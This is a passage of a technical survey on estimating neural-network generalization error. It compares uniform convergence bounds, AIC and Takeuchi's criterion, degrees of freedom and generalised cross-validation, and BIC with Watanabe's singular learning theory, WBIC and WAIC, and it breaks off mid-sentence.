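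Two-sided uniform convergence fails here too. In the simplest case, there are only junk features, and we reverse the sign of every input. If a function fits the reversed data perfectly, it predicts −y where the original outcome is y. Its average squared error on the original data is about 4σ², but its true error is about σ², so the bound on the gap between the two must be at least about 3σ².

Zhou and colleagues study interpolating functions whose weight vector is at most α times as long as the shortest one that fits. They prove that the largest true error among these functions approaches α²σ². If α is 1.1, this limit is 21% above the minimum error. If the functions don't have to fit the data perfectly, the largest gap between training and true error among functions of the same norm grows without bound. The guarantee of low error therefore requires both a small norm and a perfect fit.

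Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extend this to linear regression with Gaussian inputs in general. If T is the average squared length of an input, every interpolating function of norm at most B has a true error of at most about

B²T/n

The constant must be 1, because a bound of twice the noise variance would not show that the error approaches the minimum. An earlier bound of this form, for more general data, had a constant of 200,000 and logarithmic factors.

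When the inputs vary in far more than n weak directions, the minimum-norm solution has a norm of at most about ‖w*‖ + σ√(n/T), where w* is the true coefficient vector. Substituting this for B gives

(σ + ‖w*‖√(T/n))²

For example, with a noise variance of 0.04, ‖w*‖ = 1 and T = n/10,000, the bound is 0.0441. Here, uniform convergence explains almost all of the error of a model that has memorised noise. The proof depends on Gaussian inputs, and Koehler and colleagues leave deep networks as an open problem.

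### Bounds that depend only on the learned function

Requiring a perfect fit builds information about the training error into the bound. Bartlett and Long show that bounds for minimum-norm regression can be loose without that information. They consider any bound that depends only on the learned function, the number of examples and the confidence level, is valid for a broad set of distributions, and does not get much worse when the sample grows slightly. They construct Gaussian inputs for which the excess error (the error above the lowest possible) falls at least as fast as 1/√n, but for most sample sizes any such bound exceeds a fixed constant at least half the time.

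The proof compares two situations. In one, inputs come from a high-dimensional continuous distribution, so new inputs never coincide with training inputs and memorised noise does little harm. In the other, there are only 2n possible inputs, and about half of them appear in the training set. New examples often repeat training inputs, and the model then predicts the noisy outcome it memorised. If an input occurred once in training, its memorised outcome and its new outcome have independent noise, which doubles the expected squared error.

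Once the outcomes of repeated inputs are averaged, the learned functions have the same distribution in both situations. A bound that depends only on the function must be large enough for the bad case, so it is too large for the good one. The training error would distinguish the two cases, because no function can fit two different outcomes for the same input. The result is compatible with the bound of Koehler and colleagues partly for this reason, and partly because their bound limits the gap, whereas the impossibility result concerns excess error.

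### Why no bound is tight for every distribution

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves a broader result that does not depend on uniform convergence. If a class has VC dimension d and there are at most d/2 training examples, no bound based only on the training set, the learned function and the class can be uniformly tight, meaning close to the true error for every algorithm and every distribution.

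In the earlier example, a class shatters d equally likely points with random labels. If the training set contains half of them, an algorithm that chooses at random among the labellings that fit the training data has a true error of about 25%, but one that happens to favour the correct labelling has a true error of zero. The training set and the learned function can look the same in both cases, so any estimate of the true error based on them is wrong by at least about 12.5 percentage points in one case. If d is much larger than the sample, this rises to about 25 points.

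Knowing the algorithm helps when, for example, it always returns the same function, because its true error is then close to its training error. But Gastpar and colleagues also prove that if an algorithm learns part of a sufficiently rich class well, its success can be impossible to verify from the training data, because other distributions produce similar data but make it fail. In one family of problems with 11 labels, the algorithm's true error is either zero or about 91%. No estimate can be within 45 percentage points of that error with a probability above 60% for every distribution, while choosing between the two values by coin toss achieves 50%.

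A bound can avoid this result in two ways. It can state the distributions for which it is tight, as with the Gaussian inputs above, or it can assume something about the algorithm that prevents the algorithm from learning the problematic part of the class. The theorem does not show that a given bound is loose for a given network and data set. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may reasonably regard uniform tightness as unimportant. The proof allows arbitrary relations between images and labels, but someone who trains a classifier on photographs has good reason to expect more regularity.

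The theorem also does not cover methods that use additional data. A held-out test set measures the error without any theory of complexity. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* describes a method that needs only unlabelled images, in which two networks are trained separately and the error is estimated by how often they disagree. The disagreement rate was close to the test error for several image classifiers. The explanation for this requires a group of such networks to be calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the predictions the group makes with 80% confidence are right.

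### Loose bounds, limited techniques and capacity

The spectral bound of about 730,000 for the example network is loose, but a different measure of the weights might do better, as Lei and Xie's path norm did for two-layer networks. Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem is stronger because it covers every two-sided uniform convergence bound, including those nobody has proved yet, but it holds only for particular classifiers and data. Glasgow and colleagues expect uniform convergence to work again in their own similar problems when there are far more examples than input dimensions.

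Capacity can still matter when a bound is loose or a technique is limited. In the regression problem with junk features, the largest error among interpolating functions grows with the square of the permitted norm, which is a measure of capacity.

### What transfers to trained networks

Uniform convergence bounds remain valid for trained networks, but their tightest form is impractical to compute because it depends on what training would produce on every typical data set. Finding a bad data set can show that this form is vacuous, but only when the data has a suitable symmetry. In the MNIST experiments, the norm-based bounds were larger for networks trained on more data, even though those networks were better.

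The bound for interpolating functions is informative and follows the true error closely in Gaussian linear regression, but nobody has shown that it transfers to deep networks. The surrogate approach is easier to apply to deep networks, because the surrogate can be a compressed or randomised version of the trained network. A guarantee for this modified network does not automatically cover the original, but someone who needs a certified error rate can use the modified network instead.

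## AIC and the effective number of parameters

A bound on the gap between training and test loss has to hold even for unlucky training sets, which is one reason the bounds for large networks are so loose. AIC instead estimates the average gap over training sets. For a model fitted by maximum likelihood, it estimates the gap in log-loss as the number of parameters divided by the number of training examples.

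### Where the penalty comes from

Suppose we measure a quantity n times, and each measurement is an unknown mean plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the mean is the average of the measurements. Apart from a constant, the log-loss of an estimate m on a measurement x is ½(x − m)². The average minimizes the training loss, so its training loss is lower than that of the true mean, typically by 1/(2n) nats per measurement. On new measurements, the true mean has the lowest expected loss, and the expected loss of the average is typically higher by 1/(2n). The training loss of the average therefore typically underestimates its loss on new measurements by 1/n.

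The same reasoning works for p parameters. Let θ* be the parameters with the lowest expected loss on new data and θ̂ the fitted ones. Write L for the loss on new data and L̂ for the training loss. Near a minimum, a smooth loss is approximately quadratic, so

L(θ̂) ≈ L(θ*) + ½(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀH(θ̂ − θ*)

L̂(θ*) ≈ L̂(θ̂) + ½(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀH(θ̂ − θ*)

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Since θ* does not depend on the training set, L̂(θ*) equals L(θ*) on average. The expected gap is therefore the average of (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀH(θ̂ − θ*). When n is large, θ̂ is normally distributed around θ* with covariance H⁻¹CH⁻¹/n, where C describes how much the gradient of the loss varies between examples. This gives an expected gap of

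trace(CH⁻¹)/n

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the model is correctly specified, meaning that θ* gives the true distribution, C and H both equal the Fisher information matrix. This matrix measures how quickly the model's predicted probabilities change as the parameters change. CH⁻¹ is then the identity matrix, whose trace is p, and

AIC = training log-loss per example + p/n

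Akaike's original version is 2n times as large, which does not affect how it ranks models.

For the example network, the penalty is 1,000,000/50,000 = 20 nats per image, while uniform guessing has a loss of only 2.3 nats. A network with a loss of 20 nats typically gives the right class a probability of about two in a billion. AIC would therefore rank guessing above this network even if the network fitted the training data perfectly. The penalty would fall below 2.3 nats only with fewer than about 115,000 weights or more than about 434,000 images.

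The derivation assumes large n and fixed p. LaMont and Wiggins (2015), in *Information-based inference for singular models and finite sample sizes*, calculate how wrong AIC can be on small samples. If the only unknown is the variance of Gaussian noise, the correct total penalty for n observations is n/(n − 2) nats, while AIC always uses 1. The correct penalty is 1.25 with 10 observations, 2 with 4, and infinite with 2 or fewer.

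AIC also requires a unique θ*, an invertible H and a θ̂ that minimises the training loss. A classifier that gets every training image right usually fails the last condition. Scaling up the weights of its final layer raises the probability it assigns to the correct labels, so the training log-loss keeps falling and no finite weights minimise it.

### Parameters that have no effect

Suppose a network has a single hidden unit and computes a·tanh(bx). If a is zero, the output is zero for every b. The derivative of the output with respect to b is then also zero, so the Fisher matrix has a row of zeros and no inverse. If the true function is zero, every pair with a = 0 or b = 0 is equally good, so there is no single θ* to expand around.

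A model is regular if different parameters give different distributions, the Fisher matrix is invertible at the true parameters, and the fitted parameters are normally distributed around the true ones when n is large. Otherwise it is singular. *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition and classes deep networks as singular.

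ReLU networks are singular at every setting of their weights. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves every output unchanged, so each unit adds at least one direction in which the weights can change without effect. The example network has about 3,000 units. Subtracting one parameter for each would lower its AIC penalty by only 0.06 nats, so this symmetry alone does not explain why a penalty of 20 nats is too large.

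Redundant units have a more serious effect. Fukumizu (2003), in *Likelihood ratio of unidentifiable models and multilayer neural networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer of tanh units and more units than the true function needs. In a regular model, fitting lowers the total training loss below that of the true function by about p/2 nats on average, however large n is. In these networks, the reduction grows without bound as n increases, and with at least two redundant units it can grow at least as fast as log n.

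This happens because two redundant units can together form a bump over any interval of inputs, and training can place that bump where the noise looks most like a signal. The noise in separate intervals is independent, so the best of m intervals lowers the total training loss by roughly log m nats, compared with half a nat for an ordinary parameter. More data allow more and narrower intervals, so the reduction keeps growing.

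*On the Problem in Model Selection of Neural Network Regression* (Hagiwara, 2002) examines the extreme case in which the training outcomes are pure noise. The network's expected training error is lower than a regular model's, and its expected error on new outcomes is higher, so AIC's penalty is too small in this case.

LaMont and Wiggins give examples of singular models in which AIC's penalty is too small and too large. In the first, at most one of many measured quantities has a nonzero mean, and which one is unknown. AIC counts one continuous parameter. But if all the means are zero, fitting selects the largest noise value, and with 100 quantities the correct penalty is about 7.7 nats. In the second, the possible means form a narrow cone in ten dimensions. AIC counts nine parameters, but near the tip the cone is almost a line, and the correct penalty is about 1 nat.

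AIC's penalty of 20 nats is clearly too large for the example network, although Fukumizu's and Hagiwara's results suggest that AIC penalises networks too little. Those results concern small networks fitted by exact maximum likelihood, and Fukumizu's also assume that the network stays fixed as n grows. The example network has more weights than images, and gradient descent does not necessarily find the weights that fit the noise most closely.

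LaMont and Wiggins propose treating the fitted model as true, generating data from it, refitting the model and measuring the average gap. For a large network, this requires many training runs. The method would fail for a network that gives every training label a probability close to 1. Labels it generated for the same images would nearly always match the originals, so the estimated gap would be close to zero.

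### Replacing the parameter count with a trace

Kei Takeuchi's 1976 criterion drops the assumption that the model is correct and keeps the penalty as trace(CH⁻¹)/n. If the measurements in the first example have variance 4 but the model assumes 1, then C is 4, H is 1, and the penalty is 4/n, which equals the expected gap.

*Network Information Criterion* (Murata, Yoshizawa and Amari, 1994) derives the same penalty for other loss functions, including losses with a regularisation term, and for networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. Its purpose is to choose the number of hidden units. The paper warns that the criterion, like AIC, is reliable only for nested models, where each candidate contains the smaller ones as special cases. A model's training loss differs from its expected loss by chance, by an amount of order 1/√n, while each parameter adds only about 1/n to the penalty. With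 50,000 examples, the chance difference is over 200 times larger than the penalty for one parameter. In nested models, this difference is largely the same for every candidate and cancels out, but it may not cancel between two different architectures.

The restriction to nested models creates another difficulty. If the smaller of two nested networks can produce the true function, the larger one has redundant units and is singular. *Upper bound of the expected training error of neural network regression* (Hagiwara, Hayasaka and colleagues, 2001) points out that the expansion behind the network information criterion does not apply then. The criterion can therefore fail when it should reject unnecessary units.

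Weight decay makes the penalty easier to interpret. John Moody showed in 1991 that it leads to an effective number of parameters in non-linear regression. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of the curvature matrix (its curvatures along perpendicular directions) and λ is the strength of the weight decay, the effective number is

s₁/(s₁ + λ) + s₂/(s₂ + λ) + …

With λ = 1, a direction of curvature 100 counts as 0.99 of a parameter, one of curvature 1 as half, and one of curvature 0.01 as about 0.01. The data determine the weight along the first direction, while weight decay holds the weight along the last close to zero. Together, the three directions count as about 1.5 parameters.

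The effective number of parameters for a large network may be far below p. *Flatness is a False Friend* (Granziol, 2020) shows that the rank of a feed-forward network's Hessian (its number of non-zero eigenvalues) is at most a constant times the number of units times the number of classes. The example network has 3,000 units and 10 classes, so the bound is 30,000 times the constant. If the constant were 1, the penalty would be at most 0.6 nats per image instead of 20.

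### Takeuchi's criterion on trained networks

The matrices C and H have a row and a column for every weight. Naganuma and colleagues estimate that storing the full Hessian of even a small image network, ResNet-8, would take more than 200 terabytes. They therefore kept only the diagonal entries, or divided the trace of C by the trace of H. With these approximations, they computed the criterion for networks as large as VGG-16, which has about 134 million weights.

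They trained more than 5,000 networks of 12 architectures on four data sets. The estimated penalty correlated well with the gap for networks close to the neural tangent kernel regime, in which a network is so wide that it behaves almost like a linear model. The correlation weakened or disappeared further from this regime. It was negative for a small three-layer network without shortcut connections, even when they computed the matrices exactly, so the approximations did not cause the negative correlation.

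Naganuma and colleagues argue that networks in the linear regime meet the conditions of the derivation. This is doubtful for overparameterised networks, because a linear model with more parameters than examples has infinitely many perfect fits. The Fisher matrix estimated from the training data is also not invertible. With ten classes, each image contributes at most nine independent directions, so 50,000 images determine at most 450,000 of the million directions in the example network's parameter space. Such calculations usually add a small number to the diagonal before inverting the matrix, and the result can depend on that number.

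In an earlier test, Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (*On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization*, 2019) instead ignored all eigenvalues below a set fraction of the largest. Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (*Flatness After All?*, 2025) replace this arbitrary cutoff with the weight decay used in training, which gives Moody's formula, and call the result the soft rank. They show that the gap is approximately the soft rank divided by n if the network is calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies, and its errors are unrelated to certain derivatives of its outputs.

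For a network that is not calibrated, the soft rank must be multiplied by the ratio of the trace of C to the trace of the Fisher matrix. This ratio compares the network's squared errors with its uncertainty. Suppose a two-class network gives its chosen class a probability of 0.99 on every image. If it is right on every training image, the ratio on the training data is about 0.01. If it is wrong on 5% of new images, the ratio on new data is about 5. A penalty estimated from the training data would therefore be too small by a factor of nearly 500. Shoham and colleagues conclude that no one can reliably estimate this part of the gap from training data when a network overfits. Naganuma and colleagues estimated their penalties from validation data (examples held back from training).

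Shoham and colleagues then tested how well the soft rank alone, computed from training data, predicts the gap. They used two small fully connected networks and a three-layer convolutional one, with images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) reduced to 7 × 7 grey pixels. The training sets had 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 images, and weight decay, batch size and learning rate also varied. Kendall's τ, their measure of agreement, is the share of pairs of networks that a measure puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order:

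| Measure, from training data | Kendall's τ with the gap | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Soft rank of the Fisher matrix | 0.84 | 92% |
| Log-determinant of the Fisher matrix, with weight decay | 0.82 | 91% |
| Soft rank, layer-by-layer approximation | 0.78 | 89% |
| Soft rank, diagonal entries only | 0.68 | 84% |
| Trace of the Fisher matrix | 0.28 | 64% |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.08 | 54% |

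The last two are common measures of flatness, or how little the loss changes around a network's weights. The idea is that flatter networks predict better. According to Granziol, one reason these measures mislead is that large weights can make the curvature small when the loss is low. Networks trained with weight decay, which keeps weights small, can therefore look sharper than others while predicting better.

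The high correlation for the soft rank is encouraging, but part of it may come from the design of the experiments. The strength of weight decay, which appears in the formula for the soft rank, varied by a factor of ten million. Stronger weight decay directly lowers the soft rank and usually also narrows the gap. The ranking also became less accurate for networks that overfitted more. Shoham and colleagues introduce the experiments as a comparison with cross-validation, which trains a model several times and tests it each time on a different held-back part of the data. But they report correlations only for curvature measures, so the results don't show whether the soft rank is more useful than testing on held-back data.

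### Degrees of freedom

Another way to define the effective number of parameters does not use curvature. For squared error, with outcomes y that have noise of variance σ² and fitted values ŷ, Bradley Efron's definition of degrees of freedom is

df = [Cov(ŷ₁, y₁) + … + Cov(ŷₙ, yₙ)] / σ²

With Gaussian noise and a smooth fitting method, the degrees of freedom equal the expected rate at which each fitted value changes with its own outcome, summed over the training set. A model that always predicts the same constant has zero degrees of freedom, and ordinary linear regression on p features has p. Degrees of freedom can be defined for any fitting method, including early stopping.

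If we measured new outcomes at the same inputs, the expected squared error would exceed the training error by exactly 2σ² × df/n. This holds for any sample size, even if the model is incorrect.

When a model interpolates, each fitted value equals its outcome and moves with it one for one, so df = n for every interpolating fit. The training error is zero and the estimated error is 2σ². This estimate is correct, because the memorised outcome and a new one each have their own noise, with variance σ². In the earlier regression example with 40 observations, the fits on 60 and 100 features both have 40 degrees of freedom, and both would have an error of 0.08 on new outcomes at the same inputs. At new inputs, their errors are 1.57 and 0.67. A criterion based on fixed inputs cannot rank interpolating models, because they all have the same expected error at those inputs.

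### Errors at new inputs

Saharon Rosset and Ryan Tibshirani extended the theory to new, random inputs. For a correct linear model fitted by least squares to n observations with Gaussian features, the expected gap is

σ² × (p/n) × (2 + (p + 1)/(n − p − 1))

In the fixed-input formula, the last bracket contains only the 2. With 40 observations and 20 features, that formula gives a gap of 1.0σ², while the random-input formula gives 1.55σ². With 38 features, the gaps are 1.9σ² and about 39σ², so the random-input formula includes the peak in test error near a perfect fit.

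In 2024, Pratik Patil, Jin-Hong Du and Tibshirani used this kind of formula to redefine degrees of freedom. They measure a model's gap at new inputs, then define its degrees of freedom as the number of features least squares would need to have the same gap on a simple reference problem. In one version the outcomes are pure noise, so the measure reflects only the model's response to noise. With the formula above as the reference, the fit on 60 features has about 28 degrees of freedom and the fit on 100 features has about 21. This measure distinguishes between interpolating models and ranks these two correctly, although its value depends on the distribution of the inputs.

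Alicia Curth, Alan Jeffares and Mihaela van der Schaar (2023) applied a related idea to double descent. Many methods predict with a weighted sum of the training outcomes, and large weights pass on more noise. Curth and her colleagues add up the squared weights behind each prediction, average this sum over new inputs and multiply by n. For an interpolating model, the result is always n at the training inputs but can differ at new inputs. In the regression example, it averages about 84 with 60 features and about 27 with 100 features.

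Curth and colleagues argue that Belkin and colleagues' non-neural examples of double descent combine two kinds of complexity. For decision trees, the number of leaves in a single tree increases along the first part of the horizontal axis. Once that tree fits the training data perfectly, the number of trees being averaged increases instead. Averaging smooths the predictions, so adding trees does not increase complexity in the same sense as adding leaves. When they plotted test error against their effective number of parameters, computed at new inputs, the second descent moved back toward lower complexity and the curves were consistent with the classical U shape. This explains double descent for trees, boosting and linear regression, but not necessarily for deep networks, whose predictions are not a fixed weighted sum of the training outcomes.

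Generalised cross-validation also estimates the error at new inputs, by dividing the training error by (1 − df/n)². In the regression example with 20 features, the expected training error is 0.42 and df/n is one half, so the estimate is about 1.68, close to the true 1.72. For an interpolating model the formula gives zero divided by zero, but if we add a small penalty on the coefficients and shrink it towards zero, the ratio approaches a definite limit. The limit depends on how the outcomes relate to the similarities between inputs, so it can differ between interpolating models.

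Alexander Wei, Wei Hu and Jacob Steinhardt tested generalised cross-validation in 2022 on kernel regression, which predicts from similarities between inputs. They took the similarities from large image networks and used real data sets such as CIFAR-100. Generalised cross-validation predicted the test error accurately, including in overparameterised settings, where most theoretical analyses failed to reproduce even the main patterns. They also proved that it converges to the true error under a condition from random matrix theory.

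This is the best evidence that a classical correction can work on features from real networks, but the model tested is linear and its features are fixed. In ordinary training, the features also adapt to the labels. Calculating df for the final fit alone would leave out this adaptation and could make the estimated error too low.

### The Gibbs-based AIC

Chen and colleagues keep AIC's purpose but change the learning algorithm to the Gibbs algorithm, which chooses parameters at random with probabilities proportional to a prior distribution multiplied by exp(−β × training loss). The larger β is, the more strongly the algorithm prefers parameters that fit the data. They use an exact formula for its expected gap between training and test loss, which is the symmetrised KL information between the learned parameters and the training set, divided by β. The symmetrised KL information measures how strongly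 the parameters and the training set depend on each other, and it is zero if the algorithm ignores the data.

The formula holds for any p and n and does not require a unique optimum or an invertible Fisher matrix. With log-loss and β = n, the penalty reduces to p/n under the classical conditions. In experiments with 200 training examples and a layer of random features, the test error showed double descent, but the classical AIC did not.

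The penalty is hard to compute because it depends on how the learned parameters would vary over all possible training sets, which a single training set does not show. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating the gap from validation data, which leaves the formula as an explanation of the gap rather than a way to measure it.

### When a held-out set is enough

Someone with 50,000 images could train on 45,000 and test on the other 5,000. If the network misclassifies 10% of the test images, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.4 percentage points. Testing on held-out images works for singular models and any training method, provided the held-out images come from the same population as future ones, so someone who only wants to choose a network has little need for AIC. Even if they compare 1,000 networks on the same 5,000 images, all the measured error rates are within about 3.3 percentage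 points of the true ones with 95% probability.

A criterion is more useful when data are scarce, since holding out examples makes the model worse and a small test set gives a noisy estimate. Generalised cross-validation works well here for linear and kernel methods because it uses all the data and needs only one fit. A criterion can also help explain the gap between training and test error, whereas a test set only measures it.

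Naganuma and colleagues also suggest using Takeuchi's criterion to stop unpromising training runs early. In their trial with ResNet-8 on CIFAR-10, selecting runs by the criterion kept the one that ended up performing best, while selecting by validation loss kept the one that finished third. This is weak evidence that the criterion can replace a held-out set, because it comes from a single trial and they estimated the penalties from validation data.

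### What transfers to trained networks

AIC is easy to compute for a neural network, but its assumptions don't hold for one, and its penalty for the example network is far too large to be informative. It also favours the smaller of two overparameterised networks even when the larger one predicts better, because their training losses are similar and the penalty rises with the number of parameters, p.

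Takeuchi's criterion and the network information criterion allow the model to be incorrect but still require it to be regular. Approximations make them computable for large networks, and their penalties track the generalization gap in networks that behave almost linearly. The soft rank ordered small networks well using only training data, but it needs held-out data to give the size of the gap for an overfitted network.

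Efron's degrees of freedom remain valid for an interpolating network trained with squared error, but they do not help to choose between such networks. Versions defined for new inputs do help to choose between linear and kernel models. Generalised cross-validation is the most practical of these, and it also applies to a model fitted on a network's fixed features. The Gibbs-based AIC requires the weakest assumptions about the model, but it applies to a randomised algorithm, and its penalty is hard to compute without validation data, which would make the penalty unnecessary.

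## BIC, the marginal likelihood and redundant parameters

Per training example, BIC replaces AIC's penalty of p/n with (p/2)(log n)/n. For the example network, this raises the penalty from 20 nats per image to 108. Unlike AIC, BIC approximates the marginal likelihood, and most attempts to repair BIC for networks start by approximating that likelihood better.

### From the marginal likelihood to BIC

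The marginal likelihood of a model is the probability of the training data D, averaged over all the model's possible parameters w. A prior distribution φ, chosen before seeing the data, determines how much each setting counts:

p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) φ(w) dw

For example, suppose ten tosses of a coin give six heads. A model in which the coin is fair gives this exact sequence a probability of 1/1,024. A second model allows any probability of heads between 0 and 1, all equally likely beforehand. At its best value, 0.6, it gives the sequence a probability of about 1/837, so maximum likelihood prefers it. But its average over all values is only 1/2,310, so the marginal likelihood favours the fair coin. The average is lower because the second model gives more of its probability to sequences with many more heads than tails, or the reverse. If there had been nine heads, its average would be 1/110, and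 the marginal likelihood would clearly favour it.

For most models nobody can calculate the integral exactly. Laplace's approximation treats the likelihood as a single peak around the maximum-likelihood parameters ŵ. Near ŵ, the total log-likelihood falls by about ½n(w − ŵ)ᵀH(w − ŵ), where H is again the curvature of the average loss. The likelihood is therefore a Gaussian bump whose width in each direction is proportional to 1/√n. With p directions, its volume is proportional to n^(−p/2), and the negative logarithm of that is (p/2) log n. In full, with L̂ for the average training loss,

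−log p(D) ≈ nL̂(ŵ) + (p/2) log n − (p/2) log 2π + ½ log det H − log φ(ŵ)

BIC keeps the first two terms. The other three do not grow with n, so for a fixed model they matter less as the data accumulate. For the six heads, BIC gives 7.88 nats, and the exact value is 7.75.

However, the dropped terms grow with p. For the example network, (p/2) log 2π alone is about 919,000 nats, or 18 nats per image. The remaining penalty adds 5.4 nats for every weight, even if the weight has no effect on the network's output. It would fall below 2.3 nats per image, the loss from blind guessing, only with fewer than about 21,000 weights or more than about 3.3 million images.

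### Finding the true model and predicting well

If one of the candidate models contains the true distribution, the probability that BIC selects the smallest such model approaches 1 as the sample size grows. Statisticians call this property consistency. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian Information Criterion for Singular Models*, point out that many other penalties are also consistent, so consistency alone does not explain the factor of log n in BIC's penalty.

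A rule that is good at rejecting redundant parameters also rejects some that would improve predictions. This can happen even with a single extra parameter. If the parameter is redundant, fitting it still raises the log-likelihood by more than 1 nat about 16% of the time, and AIC then keeps it. BIC keeps it only if the rise exceeds ½ log n. With 50,000 examples that is 5.4 nats, which a redundant parameter achieves only about 0.1% of the time. If the parameter instead has a small real effect, including it improves predictions when the effect adds up to more than half a nat over all the training examples, but BIC usually leaves it out unless the total is close to 5 nats.

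### When the peak is not a Gaussian bump

In a singular model, the best parameters can form curves or surfaces. The likelihood stays the same along them however much data there is, so the volume of parameters that fit well shrinks more slowly than n^(−p/2) as n grows.

Drton and Plummer measured this penalty for a mixture of two normal distributions with three parameters, two means and a mixing weight. They simulated data sets of 50 to 100 observations and estimated each marginal likelihood by averaging over ten million random draws from the prior. The penalty grew as 1.49 log n when the data came from two well-separated components, close to BIC's 1.5 log n, but as only 0.81 log n when the data came from a single normal distribution. In that case the second component was redundant, and many parameter values remove its effect, because its mean can equal the first component's or its weight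 can be zero.

Sumio Watanabe worked out the general rule in a series of papers from 1999 onwards. As Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, summarises it, for large n

−log p(D) ≈ nL̂(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

Here w₀ is any of the best possible parameters, λ is the learning coefficient (which mathematicians call the real log canonical threshold), and m is a whole number called the multiplicity.

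Both numbers describe a volume. Let K(w) be the amount by which the expected loss at w exceeds the lowest possible. Leaving aside sampling noise, the data reduce the weight of each setting by a factor of exp(−nK(w)). Settings with K far below 1/n keep nearly all their weight, and settings with K far above 1/n lose nearly all of it. The marginal likelihood therefore depends on how much of the prior lies where K is below 1/n. When ε is small, the share of the prior with K below ε is roughly proportional to

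ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Substituting 1/n for ε and taking the negative logarithm gives Watanabe's penalty. In a regular model K is quadratic, so the region is an ellipsoid whose p axes are each proportional to √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(p/2), which gives λ = p/2, m = 1 and the BIC penalty.

The small network a·tanh(bx) behaves differently when the true function is zero. Near zero, K is proportional to a²b², so the good parameters form a cross along the two axes. If the prior is uniform over values of a and b between −1 and 1, and K equals a²b², the share with K below ε is exactly √ε × (1 + ½ log 1/ε). This means that λ = ½ and m = 2. BIC would use 1, half the number of parameters. The table compares this network with a regular model in which K is a² + b²:

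| Training examples n | Share of prior with K below 1/n, a·tanh(bx) | Same share, regular model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 0.79% |
| 10,000 | 5.6% | 0.0079% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.79% | 0.000079% |

With 50,000 examples, Watanabe's formula gives a penalty of 3.0 nats, and BIC gives 10.8.

More complicated models require a change of coordinates that turns K into a product of powers. Watanabe's example is a network with three parameters and K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. In suitable new coordinates, K becomes u²v⁴ times a factor that never reaches zero, and the change of coordinates multiplies volumes by |uv²|. For each coordinate, we add 1 to its power in the volume factor and divide by its power in K. This gives 2/2 = 1 for u and 3/4 for v. The smallest ratio is λ, and m is the number of coordinates that share it. Here m = 1 and λ = 3/4, where BIC would use 3/2. A theorem Heisuke Hironaka proved in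 1964 guarantees that such coordinates exist, but finding them for a large network is impractical.

If the prior is smooth and positive everywhere, λ is never more than p/2. For the example network, λ log n would fall below the loss from blind guessing if λ were less than about 10,600, whereas BIC uses 500,000 in place of λ. The theorem does not establish that λ is this small. It describes a fixed network as n grows without limit, and it requires the loss to be an analytic function of the weights (one that equals a convergent power series near every point). Networks of tanh units satisfy this requirement, but ReLU networks do not. Another of Watanabe's conditions can fail if a singular model cannot produce the true distribution, and a network trained on photographs probably cannot.

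### Singular BIC and its circularity problem

The learning coefficient depends on the true distribution, which we are trying to discover when we select a model. In the mixture example, λ is ¾ if one component is enough and 3/2 if two are needed, so to calculate the penalty for a second component we would first have to know whether it is redundant.

Estimating the true distribution and looking up its λ does not help, because fitted components almost never coincide exactly. The estimate would almost always look like a genuine two-component mixture, giving λ = 3/2. Drton and Plummer instead consider, for each model, every smaller model inside it that might contain the truth. They approximate the marginal likelihood in each case and average the results, weighted by how probable the smaller models are given the data.

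Those probabilities depend on the marginal likelihoods that the method is supposed to provide. Drton and Plummer therefore solve a system of equations in which the unknown approximations appear on both sides. The smallest model has no redundancy, so its approximation is ordinary BIC. The approximation for each larger model is then the only positive solution of a quadratic equation.

Suppose that with 100 observations a second component raises the maximum log-likelihood by 1 nat. BIC penalises the two-component model by 6.9 nats and favours a single component by odds of 37 to 1. Singular BIC penalises it by 3.9 nats, which is between the correct penalties for a redundant second component (3.5) and a non-redundant one (6.9). This reduces the odds to 1.8 to 1.

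Singular BIC is consistent under the conditions Drton and Plummer set out, and it never penalises a model more than BIC does. It also corrects BIC's known tendency to select too low a rank for a matrix of regression coefficients. With five outcomes and three predictors, BIC uses λ = 7.5 for the full model even if no predictor has any effect, when the right value is 4.5. But singular BIC needs λ for every pair of nested models, and nobody knows those values for realistic deep networks.

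### WBIC and WAIC

Watanabe's widely applicable Bayesian information criterion, WBIC, does not require calculating λ. Like the Gibbs algorithm, it weights parameters by the prior times the likelihood raised to a power β between 0 and 1. Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary posterior distribution.

The log marginal likelihood equals the expected log-likelihood under this distribution, averaged over all β from 0 to 1. Some single β therefore gives its exact value, and Watanabe proved that this β approaches 1/log n. WBIC is the expected total training loss at β = 1/log n. In a singular model, the expected loss is about λ/β above the minimum, so setting β to 1/log n gives a penalty of λ log n. With 50,000 examples, β is 0.092, so each example has less than a tenth of its usual weight.

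In *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (Friel, McKeone and colleagues, 2015), WBIC performed adequately on a range of regular and singular models when the priors were informative. But it could systematically overestimate the marginal likelihood, especially in small samples. In *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, Imai (2019) identified a term responsible for this and corrected for it, which reduced the bias.

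A second criterion, WAIC, is the counterpart of AIC for singular models. It estimates the log-loss on new data when predictions are averaged over the ordinary posterior, with β = 1. WAIC adds a penalty to the training loss of these averaged predictions. The penalty is the variance of the log-probability of the right answer across the posterior, averaged over the training examples. In a regular model that contains the true distribution, the penalty is about p/n, as in AIC. Redundant parameters that never change the predictions add nothing to it.

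Computing both criteria normally takes two rounds of sampling, one at each β. Hayashi, Kutsuna and Takamuku (2025), in *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models*, derived an equation for converting one into the other:

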